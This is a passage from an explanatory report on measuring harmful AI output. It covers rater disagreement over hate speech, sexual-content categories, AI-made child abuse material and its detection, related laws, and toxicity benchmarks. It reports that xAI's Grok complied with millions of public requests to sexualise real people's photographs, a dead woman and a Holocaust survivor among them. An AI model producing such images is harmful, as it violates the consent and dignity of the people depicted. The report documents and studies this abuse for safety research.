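The lower figures are approximate because each unsafe image has only one label, and some of the excluded images might also have fit a remaining category. None of the rates measures how often a generator produces unsafe images, because the team found the images by searching for unsafe keywords.

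The choice of list can also change which generator looks safer. A generator that refuses to produce nudity but readily produces images of politicians would look less safe under UnsafeBench than under I2P, and one that does the opposite would look safer.

AILuminate's rates for individual categories also may not match the harms in the responses, because it assigns each unsafe response to the category of the prompt. If a prompt about defamation leads a chatbot to help with a crime instead, the failure counts against the chatbot's defamation score. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

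Labels between safe and unsafe, such as "controversial", also complicate comparisons between guard models. Zaratiana and colleagues compared guard models by converting every judgment to the labels each benchmark used. For the same text, a model's unsafe rate is higher if "controversial" counts as unsafe than if it counts as safe.

Two papers' unsafe rates are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same categories and definitions. When papers report each category separately, readers can compare the categories they share. If researchers released the outputs, where the law and the people depicted allow it, others could relabel them using a different list of categories.

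## What makes content hateful, and why do raters disagree?

Hate speech is content that attacks or demeans people for a protected trait, such as race, religion, sex or disability. Applying that definition to a particular post or picture takes judgment, and the people whose labels train classifiers often disagree.

### Hate speech and its neighbours

Toxicity is broader than hate speech because it covers rude, disrespectful or abusive language whether or not it involves a protected trait. Offensive language insults or upsets people, and some readers include swearing that isn't aimed at anyone. Harassment is hostile or threatening behaviour towards a particular person or group, and it is often repeated. A rude remark about a colleague's haircut is toxic but not hateful, and many such remarks to that colleague in one day would be harassment.

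Implicit hate demeans a group without openly abusive words. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues list euphemism, sarcasm and metaphor among the ways writers convey hostility indirectly, and readers may need background knowledge to recognise it. Researchers don't distinguish hate speech from harassment consistently. Zhang and colleagues put Meta's and X's descriptions of attacks based on race or disability under harassment, although many researchers would call such attacks hate speech.

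Some cases are hard to classify under any of these definitions. A news report may quote a slur that someone shouted at a match. Counter-speech, which answers hateful claims, may repeat a claim to rebut it. Both contain hateful language without endorsing it. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, told their raters that documenting a hate incident is different from promoting it.

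Reclaimed slurs are even harder to judge. Members of a targeted group may use a slur among themselves as a sign of solidarity, but the same word from an outsider could be an attack. A rater who sees only the text often can't tell who wrote it.

A polite sentence can be hateful. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) includes a post whose writer dislikes having Black doctors and calls this a personal preference. The post contains no swearing or slurs, but it demeans Black doctors because of their race.

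The meaning of a symbol in an image can depend on the rest of the scene. Raters in a study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues disagreed about a generated picture of a rally with UK flags. The flag is not a hate symbol, but a viewer might see the rally as an anti-immigrant demonstration or as an ordinary patriotic event.

### How researchers make a label

Researchers usually start by collecting posts or images and writing guidelines. Typically, three to five raters then label each item independently, and the researchers combine the ratings into one label, often by majority vote. HateXplain, a widely used dataset of 20,148 posts, has three ratings per post, each either "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal".

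Raters are sometimes asked to apply a definition and sometimes asked for their own opinion. Sap and colleagues asked for opinions because they wanted to study how perceptions vary. Detailed guidelines don't guarantee agreement. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cites a 2017 study of German hate speech in which raters had such guidelines but agreement was still low.

The rule for combining ratings can matter as much as the guidelines. Giakoumoglou and colleagues used a four-point scale (no, mild, moderate, extreme), averaged at least four ratings per image and counted everything from "mild" upwards as unsafe. Under this rule, 34% of images made from prompts for harmful stereotypes counted as hateful. If "mild" had counted as safe, the figure would have been 10%. The same change would have reduced the share of images from gore prompts that counted as violent only from 89% to 85%.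 The difference is smaller because gore was usually obvious, while much of the hateful content was borderline.

### Measuring agreement

The percentage of items on which raters agree can be misleading. If nearly all the images in a set are harmless, two people who label them at random, but rarely choose "hateful", will still agree most of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

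Suppose two raters label 100 images:

| | Rater B: hateful | Rater B: not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: hateful | 10 | 10 |
| Rater A: not hateful | 10 | 70 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 images, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater calls 20% of the images hateful. By chance, both would say "hateful" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and "not hateful" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), which makes chance agreement 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Their 80% agreement is only a little better than the 68% expected by chance.

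If each rater had called half of the images hateful, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. Kappa therefore depends on how common harmful items are, so comparisons between datasets are only approximate.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues had eight people rate 1,500 generated images. Using Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, they found much higher agreement on sex and violence than on hate:

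| Category | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 0.85 |
| Sexually explicit content | 0.85 |
| Self-harm | 0.80 |
| Harmful stereotypes | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.61 |

All eight raters had a Greek cultural background, so cultural differences between them can't explain much of the gap. A more varied group might agree even less about hate and stereotypes, which often depend on local symbols and history.

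### What do raters disagree about?

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the three raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts in HateXplain. In the test set, they disagreed on 68% of the posts with the final label "offensive", about half of those labelled "hate speech" and 36% of those labelled "normal".

Muhumuza and colleagues emphasise the line between hateful and offensive. Of the 950 test posts without a unanimous label, 405 (42.6%) had only "hate speech" and "offensive" ratings, so the raters agreed that the post was harmful but disagreed about how. In the other 57%, at least one rater considered the post normal, so raters more often disagreed about whether a post was harmful at all.

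Some disagreements could come from careless reading. HateXplain allows a partial check, because its raters also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues took pairs of raters in which one chose "hate speech" and the other "offensive", and divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number that either had highlighted. This ratio was at least half for 58% of the pairs, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words.

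This suggests that many raters noticed the same words and judged them differently. It doesn't rule out carelessness, because one rater's slip can turn a unanimous vote into a two-to-one split. Raters may also have highlighted the same words because a short post can have only one or two worth highlighting.

### Does it matter who the raters are?

A rater's beliefs can affect their ratings more than their race does. Sap and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts, some of them anti-Black, and then answer questions about their attitudes, including some that measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists. People who scored higher on racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less racist. The correlation was −0.57, on a scale from −1 to 1, so differences in these beliefs account for about a third of the variation in the ratings. More conservative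 people also found these posts less racist, with a correlation of −0.44.

Black raters found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white raters did (an average of 3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and raters with more racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings. Both studies are correlational and limited to the United States.

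These attitudes may carry over into classifiers. On anti-Black posts, Perspective API's toxicity scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot.

For generated images, differences between demographic groups are mostly small. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, built a dataset called DIVE from the ratings of 637 people in 30 groups, which combined two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 pairs of a prompt and an image, on a five-point scale of harm. The table shows the probability that a rater from the first group would give a higher score for personal harm than a rater from the second, where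 0.50 means no difference:

| Comparison | Probability |
|---|---|
| Black raters against white raters | 0.57 |
| Women against men | 0.55 |
| Ages 18–27 against 44 and over | 0.503 |

Small average differences can still change some decisions. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a typical safety evaluation by repeatedly drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else. Raters in each of the South Asian, Latino and Black groups flagged as biased 24 to 28 images that the other raters would probably have passed. That is around 6% of the 450 pairs in the bias category, so an evaluation with few raters from these groups could miss some harmful images.

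Agreement across the whole DIVE dataset was only 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa. But the team deliberately chose pairs on which earlier raters were split, so this figure is a poor guide to agreement on ordinary images and isn't comparable with the kappas reported by Giakoumoglou and colleagues.

Looking at one trait at a time can also hide differences between raters. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) reports that neither race nor gender alone had much effect on safety ratings of chatbot conversations, but the combination did. Asian women reported fewer safety problems than Asian men, while white women reported more than white men.

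Expertise is another source of disagreement. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot. After removing 19 unreliable raters, it compared the majority view of the remaining 104 with labels from trust and safety experts. The two differed on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse was true in 4%. The questions also covered misinformation, political opinions and brand endorsements, so some of the gap may come from company rules that ordinary users don't share.

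Members of the targeted group also disagree with one another about hard cases. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied three slurs, used against Black people, LGBTQ people and women. Members of each targeted community rated 100 posts containing the slur used against them. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against LGBTQ people and 0.21 for the one against women.

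Uncertainty about the writer explained only part of the disagreement. When Chance and colleagues asked raters to assume that the writer belonged to the group, agreement on whether to report the post was 0.18, compared with 0.15 when raters assumed the writer was an outsider. The study had only 21 raters, recruited through networks for AI researchers, and they received no training, which may have lowered agreement. Even so, it is good evidence against treating one or two members of a community as its representatives.

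### One label or the whole spread?

A majority vote gives the same label to a post that six out of ten raters consider hateful and one that all ten do. Muhumuza and colleagues argue that training on such labels makes a classifier overconfident. They trained one classifier on HateXplain's majority labels and another with a separate output for each rater, averaging those outputs to get a prediction. On posts that raters had split between "hate speech" and "offensive", the first classifier's average confidence when it was wrong was 0.71, and the second's was 0.50. Lower confidence is useful here because it is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

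However, the second classifier was no more accurate. It was right on 55% of posts without unanimous labels, compared with 58% for the first, while both were right on at least 80% of posts with unanimous labels. A third version, trained on the proportion of raters who chose each label, did no better than the first. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that researchers need to change how they collect labels, because new training methods alone won't solve the problem.

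That conclusion is too strong for this evidence. Their accuracy score requires one correct answer per post. If that answer is the majority's view, a classifier that has learned the minority's view is marked wrong. Averaging the outputs also hides minority views again, as they acknowledge.

Developers can keep the individual ratings when people disagree about a post, even though a filter must eventually block it or let it through. They can then set the threshold for each use. A children's app might block any post that at least 30% of raters would consider hateful, while a forum for adults might require 70%. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but the choice is explicit.

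Muhumuza and colleagues suggest sending disputed posts to human reviewers. This could work for a forum with moderators, but a chatbot has to reply within seconds, and an image service with billions of pictures a week could review only a tiny share. They also propose replacing the choice between "hate speech" and "offensive" with a scale of harm from 1 to 5, which they predict would reduce disagreement among raters. Nobody has tested this on HateXplain. A scale alone is unlikely to be enough, since Giakoumoglou and colleagues used one and still found less agreement on hate than on violence.

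Another proposal is to recruit more raters from the communities a post targets, or to give their ratings more weight. This would stop a majority from outvoting the people most affected, but the results of Chance and colleagues suggest that developers would still have to deal with disagreement within each community.

With three raters, the share who call a post hateful can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1, which is a poor estimate of what a wider public would think. Better estimates need many more raters, which is expensive. Rastogi and colleagues paid each participant $22.50, so the 637 people in their main results cost more than $14,000 for 1,000 images. They also tried a small language model as a cheaper substitute. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.23 with people's ratings when the prompt described a demographic group, and about 0.02 when it did not, though a larger model might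 do better.

Paying for many raters therefore makes sense mainly for test sets and disputed items. However many raters they use, researchers have little reason to discard the individual ratings, since a majority vote can turn them into a single label at any time but the ratings can't be recovered from that label.

### The cost to raters and researchers

Every additional rating also exposes someone to harmful material. In *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) warn that repeated exposure can cause vicarious trauma, psychological harm from other people's suffering. Raters are especially at risk because they must read closely. Members of targeted groups may find the work even harder, since the abuse is about them. Muhumuza and colleagues want more raters from these groups, but say researchers should at least pay them properly, warn them beforehand,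 make participation voluntary and offer mental health support.

Kirk and colleagues recommend telling people about the risks before they start, checking on them regularly, providing access to counselling and holding a discussion at the end. Researchers can also reduce exposure, for example by using dummy text while they write and test software. Blurring images or removing their colour may help raters, but hiding words in a text can make it impossible to label. For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues showed raters each prompt with the image hidden, then let them choose to view or skip the image.

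Publishing the research carries risks too. Kirk and colleagues describe a wave of misogynistic attacks on the lead author of a paper about gender bias. After a different paper on online misogyny was published, people posted the researchers' personal details online and complained to their funders, and politicians publicly attacked them. Kirk and colleagues advise researchers to warn their employer before publication, remove personal contact details from the web and decline interviews that are likely to be hostile.

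They also propose HarmCheck, a documentation standard for research on harmful text. A HarmCheck statement has five parts:

- **Risk of harm protocol:** who was at risk, and how the team protected them.
- **Preview:** where the content warnings appear, ideally at least a page before the first example.
- **Distance:** how the paper separates harmful examples from the authors' own words.
- **Disclaim:** where an example came from and, if it contains a false claim, the correction. This part is optional and matters most for misinformation.
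- **Respect:** how the authors limited slurs and protected the privacy and dignity of the people in the data.

Kirk and colleagues intend HarmCheck as a starting point for discussion and warn against using it as a compliance form. HarmCheck sets no minimum pay for raters and no limit on the hours they may spend on abusive material.

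## When is sexual content harmful?

Many papers put all sexual content under one label, "NSFW" (not safe for work), and report a single rate for it. The label covers four cases that differ in who is harmed and in what a developer can do about it:

| Case | What makes it harmful | What a reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Adult fiction or art that a user asked for | It reaches children, or adults who did not want it | Who will see it |
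| Explicit output that nobody asked for | The user did not want it | What the user asked for |
| Sexual image of a real person without consent | The person did not agree | Who is depicted, and whether they agreed |
| Sexual depiction of a child | The person depicted is a child | How old the person is, or appears to be |

An erotic story about invented adults, written for an adult who wanted it, wrongs nobody, although a company may still not want it in its product. Developers do not accept sexual depictions of children, regardless of consent or artistic purpose. A single NSFW rate counts all these cases together, so a generator that draws nude statues on request could have a higher rate than one that edits photographs of real classmates to show them in underwear.

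### Explicitness and consent

A nudity detector is a classifier that identifies exposed bodies or sexual acts. It suits explicit output that nobody asked for, because the problem is the explicitness itself, which is visible in the picture. It is the wrong measure for non-consensual intimate imagery because it doesn't detect whether the person shown consented. It may flag a nude painting in a museum but pass a picture of a real woman that a stranger has edited to show her in a bikini.

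Pictures without nudity can be seriously abusive. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that xAI's chatbot Grok edited an image to put a bikini on the corpse of a woman whom a US immigration agent had killed. Grok also edited an image to show a Holocaust survivor in a swastika bikini.

The best evidence on how common such edits are comes from Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026). *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* examined 1,526 public conversations on X in which a user asked Grok, xAI's chatbot built into X, for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. The team used a language model to sort the requests into 11 overlapping types. About 60% asked for more revealing clothes, 54% for a sexualised outfit and 42% for clothing removal or more nudity. The other 58% did not explicitly ask for nudity, so a detector that flags only nudity would probably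 have missed many of the results.

Reading the whole conversation can help show whether the person in a photograph consented to an edit, but it can't prove it. Fontana and colleagues checked how users referred to that person. In 57 conversations users presented themselves as the person in the photograph, and in 1,469 they referred to someone else. Users can lie about who they are, and a friend may have agreed to an edit, so the team treats this wording only as a rough guide to consent.

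A developer who can't verify consent can still refuse to sexualise any photograph of a real person. This would also block people who want to edit their own pictures, but they made up at most 4% of this sample. To apply this rule, a system must examine the request together with the uploaded photograph, as OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT Images does. Fontana and colleagues add that the system should consider the combined effect of several edits, since each may look harmless on its own.

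The rule can be hard to apply. Three raters who checked 200 of the conversations sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person or whether an edit had made it more intimate. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was about 0.73, lower than the 0.85 that Giakoumoglou and colleagues found for sexually explicit images, though the two sets of images are too different for a close comparison.

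### The Grok image-editing episode

In late December 2025, users on X began asking Grok in large numbers to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the person's own picture. A user could make and publish such an image with one public reply. Until then, abusers usually had to find a tool, upload a photograph, make the image in private and then publish it somewhere else.

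Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, made a separate estimate from a random sample of 20,000 images.

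| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images (41%) |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 3 million of 4.6 million images (65%) |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which a user asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied | 1,526 of 50,041 image conversations (3%) |

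CCDH's figure is higher partly because it counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. CCDH also did not examine the original photographs or prompts, or determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its 3 million is therefore an estimate of the number of sexualised images, not the number of victims, since some of the images may have shown people who had asked for them.

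CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children over 11 days is based on 101 images in its sample. With so few images, chance variation alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which is very large even at the lower end. This range doesn't account for mistakes in judging age.

X responded on 8 January by limiting image creation by Grok's account to paying users. The following week it said it would no longer allow images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's app or website. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

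The 65% and 3% figures are not comparable, so they do not show a twentyfold improvement. Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition and studied conversations instead of single images. They also could not retrieve the pictures in 1,436 other conversations, and X may have removed some of these for breaking its rules. If all of those had been abusive, the rate would have been just under 6%. The new limits probably reduced the abuse but did not end it, since cases appeared throughout the five weeks of the study.

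The remaining 1,526 conversations involved 839 users, but the 170 who made repeat requests accounted for 56% of the conversations, and nine people accounted for 20%. Suspending the most active accounts could therefore have prevented a good deal of abuse, unless their owners opened new ones.

The study also shows how much human checking this kind of research needs. A large language model that could read images flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed only 58% of them. The team used a single reviewer at this stage to limit exposure to disturbing material, so the final count depends partly on one person's judgement.

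Most of the conversations (86%) targeted one person, and 81% of the targets appeared to be women. The study also classed 23% of targets as private individuals, but this figure is much less reliable because the language model identified a person's public role correctly only 52% of the time.

Counting images reveals little about how they affect people. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2021 study that interviewed 75 people about image-based sexual abuse and found that its harms included isolation and a breakdown of social relationships as well as immediate distress. The interviews predate the current generators, but someone whose colleagues have seen a convincing fake may suffer in much the same way.

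### Women in the European Parliament

For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on 200 websites known to host deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women. In late September 2026, they found 50 MEPs "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of all women MEPs.

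"Associated with" includes several categories, and an MEP could be in more than one. Manipulated sexual images of only eight MEPs were online at the time, all of them women, or about 3% of women MEPs. Twenty-two MEPs appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to an app for digitally undressing people. For 37 MEPs, search results remained but the content could not be found, and Shultz and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may never have existed.

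The one-in-six figure is therefore best read as measuring exposure to this industry, not the share of women MEPs with a deepfake online. The audit also can't detect images that people make and share privately, so it may miss much of the harm. Even a page with no image can intimidate its subject. Shultz and colleagues cite research by HateAid, a German organisation, in which 22% of women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered leaving political work altogether.

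### How much child sexual abuse material is AI-made?

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK organisation that finds CSAM and works to have it removed, found 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, according to Pandey in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. That was 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, so the monthly average nearly tripled. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

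IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a slightly different 2025 total of 4,586 images, which hardly changes the comparison. These figures exclude video. IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* counts 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025.

These are counts of what analysts found and assessed, so they rise when analysts search more or receive more reports, and they do not measure how much material exists. The IWF says in its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) that AI-made material is still a relatively small proportion of all the reports it handles.

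In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 67,000 reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. In the UK, children can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, they submitted 420 reports of images they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

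### Testing a model without making anything

Researchers can measure how often an image generator produces gore by giving it a thousand prompts and counting the gory images. Doing the same for CSAM is unlawful in most countries. In the United States, even attempting to generate it is unlawful, whatever the purpose. Published rates of unsafe output from image generators therefore usually leave out CSAM, the most serious category.

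*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to judge part of this risk without producing any images. It studies LoRA adaptors, small files that specialise an open-weight image generator in a style or subject. Offenders make and trade adaptors trained on CSAM, some of which target a particular child. Sites that host adaptors receive far too many to test by hand.

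The method, Gaussian probing, compares what happens inside the generator when different adaptors are attached. It works as follows:

1. Attach the adaptor to the generator and feed in random noise, with no prompt.
2. Run the usual denoising steps, recording the activity of chosen internal layers at each step.
3. Average the recordings over all the steps, then repeat with fresh noise and average again.
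4. Stop before the software converts the result into a picture.
5. Give the averages to a simple classifier, trained on adaptors whose content is already known.

For *m* samples of noise and *T* denoising steps, the average is

Φ = (1 / *mT*) Σⱼ Σₜ *H*ⱼₜ

where *H*ⱼₜ is the recorded activity for noise sample *j* at step *t*. The idea is that an adaptor trained on sexual images shifts this activity in a characteristic direction, whatever the prompt.

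The team first trained about 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the settings so that the classifier could not rely on how a file was made. They then used real adaptors from the hosting site CivitAI and CSAM adaptors held by authorised organisations. The researchers neither possessed nor generated any CSAM.

Gaussian probing caught every CSAM adaptor for all three generators. The samples were small, however, and a method that misses some adaptors can still get a perfect score by luck. The last column shows the highest true miss rate at which a perfect score would still occur 5% of the time:

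| Generator | CSAM adaptors caught | Miss rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 of 18 | 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 of 34 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 of 74 | 4% |

False alarms were rare. The highest rate was 4.21%, for harmless FLUX adaptors. At that rate, a site that screened 100,000 harmless uploads would wrongly flag about 4,200 of them. Some adult adaptors that the classifier flagged may have been trained on CSAM, so the flagged ones need inspection before anyone counts them as errors.

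Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that the results don't show near-perfect detection in real use. The method recognises adaptors trained directly on abusive images, but it may miss a harmful capability that arises when someone combines several adaptors. It also can't show whether a generator with no adaptor could produce CSAM by combining what it has learned about children and about nudity. The method is still promising as a first screen for uploads, especially since hosting sites otherwise depend on people reporting harmful files. It was also more robust than a simpler method when the team simulated an attempt to disguise adaptors.

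Another solution is to change the law for selected testers. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised AI developers and child-safety organisations, including the IWF, check whether models can produce CSAM. They could then test ordinary generators directly, but this would expose more people to traumatic material and require strict rules on storing and deleting the results.

### Finding images that already exist

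Platforms find known CSAM by matching uploads against lists of hashes. Perceptual hashing gives similar pictures similar codes, so it can still match a picture that has been resized or compressed. It produces fewer false alarms than most other methods because a person has checked every original on the list.

Hashing also helps with AI-generated images once someone has found them. The IWF adds realistic ones to its hash list, and platforms that use the list can block further copies.

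Platforms need a classifier to detect new CSAM images. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms until recently relied on a few products whose makers published little about how well they worked. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a CSAM classifier and published an evaluation of it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The classifier's model card (OpenAI, 2026) covers training data, performance across demographic groups and known limitations. The classifier also gives a separate signal for images that may be AI-made.

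Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Flagged images would therefore be about 1.9 times (1 / 0.52) as likely to contain abuse, which matches OpenAI's statement that they were about twice as likely. The comparison doesn't give either tool's precision (the share of flagged images that are abusive), which could have doubled from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%.

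Early users reported their own results. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The first figure measures precision and the second recall, on different material, so they can't be combined into one score. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This figure is harder to interpret because a company may choose not to ban someone after a correct flag.

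A false alarm could lead to a police report about an innocent parent's photograph, so human review is essential. OpenAI offers the classifier free to approved organisations. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST maintains a free tool that does both and supports hash matching.

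### What the law requires

UK law treats realistic AI-made CSAM the same as photographic CSAM, and it prohibits some drawings and animations. The UK has also made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate such material, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

For images of adults, the rules differ more:

| | Making or sharing | Removal by platforms |
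|---|---|---|
| US | The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable adult without consent, including AI-made ones | Within 48 hours of a valid request |
| UK | Creating such an image without consent has been a crime since early 2026, as well as sharing it | Within 48 hours |
| EU | A 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing manipulated sexually explicit images without consent, where serious harm is likely | No fixed deadline |

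The EU has also agreed to ban "nudifier" apps, which undress people in photographs, as part of a package of changes to its AI rules. In October 2026, Shultz and colleagues described the package as impending and argued that the ban should extend to gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. They also pointed out that the EU places its strongest duties only on the largest online platforms, while the 200 sites they audited are small and often based outside the EU.

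These laws have the same problem as nudity detectors. The Take It Down Act covers nudity and sexual conduct, so it would not cover an edit that puts someone in an ordinary bikini, however humiliating. A law based on consent alone could be too broad and criminalise a satirical drawing of a politician in swimwear.

Removal deadlines help only if platforms act on reports. In an audit of X cited by Fontana and colleagues, reports of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals over three weeks, while copyright complaints got similar images removed quickly. The audit predates the 48-hour rule, so it suggests that a deadline was needed but can't show whether the deadline works. Another study that Fontana and colleagues cite found that new US regulation did not reduce activity on three forums where people make such images.

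### Should developers allow consensual adult content?

Developers broadly agree on prohibiting sexual content about children and non-consensual images of real people, but they disagree about erotica for adults. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy prohibited sexually explicit content, including erotic chats. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults starting that December, but the company missed that date. OpenAI's moderation classifier scores sexual content and sexual content about minors separately, so a company that uses it can block sexual content about minors while allowing other sexual content.

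Companies' policies on sexual images also vary. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images, filters blocked most of the sexual prompts. In January 2026, after X had restricted Grok's public account, Grok's app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. CivitAI hosts adaptors for adult content but tries to prevent its own image generator from producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

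The main argument for allowing adult content is that adults can legally read and view it, and that a story about invented people has no victim. Broad bans can also block sex education, literature and art. People who want erotica may move to open-weight models, where no company can check whether they are also making images of real people.

The main argument against allowing sexual content is that a system willing to draw nude adults could, through a single mistake, draw a real person or a child nude. To prevent this, the developer has to detect real faces and judge the age of invented people, and both are error-prone. Age checks for users can fail too, and they require adults to give personal data to use a chatbot for something private. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid sexual content, since many customers don't want it in their products.

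These arguments apply much more strongly to realistic images than to text. Erotic fiction about invented adults can't be mistaken for a photograph, and a character's age is usually easier to establish from a story than from a picture. A developer can therefore reasonably let adults write erotica while refusing to generate photorealistic nudes. Stories about real people need a separate rule, because a sexual story about a named classmate can humiliate her even without an image.

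## How often do language models produce hateful or sexual text?

Current chatbots usually refuse a plain request for hateful text. Older studies report much higher rates of hateful text, partly because they asked models to continue sentences instead of answering requests. No single rate covers both kinds of test. Researchers know less about sexual text, which counts as a failure only if the developer prohibits it.

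### RealToxicityPrompts

In an influential early test, *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, taking 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long on average, as a prompt. A model then wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective API scored every continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1.

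The team reported two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. For *N* prompts, where *sᵢⱼ* is the score of continuation *j* of prompt *i*:

Expected maximum toxicity = (1 / *N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *sᵢⱼ*

Toxicity probability = (number of prompts with maxⱼ *sᵢⱼ* ≥ 0.5) / *N*

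Here is an invented example with three prompts and four continuations each:

| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest score | At least one toxic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 | Yes |
| B | 0.03, 0.20, 0.12, 0.31 | 0.31 | No |
| C | 0.40, 0.84, 0.71, 0.15 | 0.84 | Yes |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.31 + 0.84) / 3, or 0.59. Toxicity probability is 2 out of 3, or 0.67. But only 3 of the 12 continuations are toxic, so a user who asked for one continuation of a random prompt would get toxic text 25% of the time.

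Gehman and colleagues tested five models, none of them trained to refuse anything. CTRL appears twice because its users could set it to write like a web page or like Wikipedia:

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
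| CTRL (web) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

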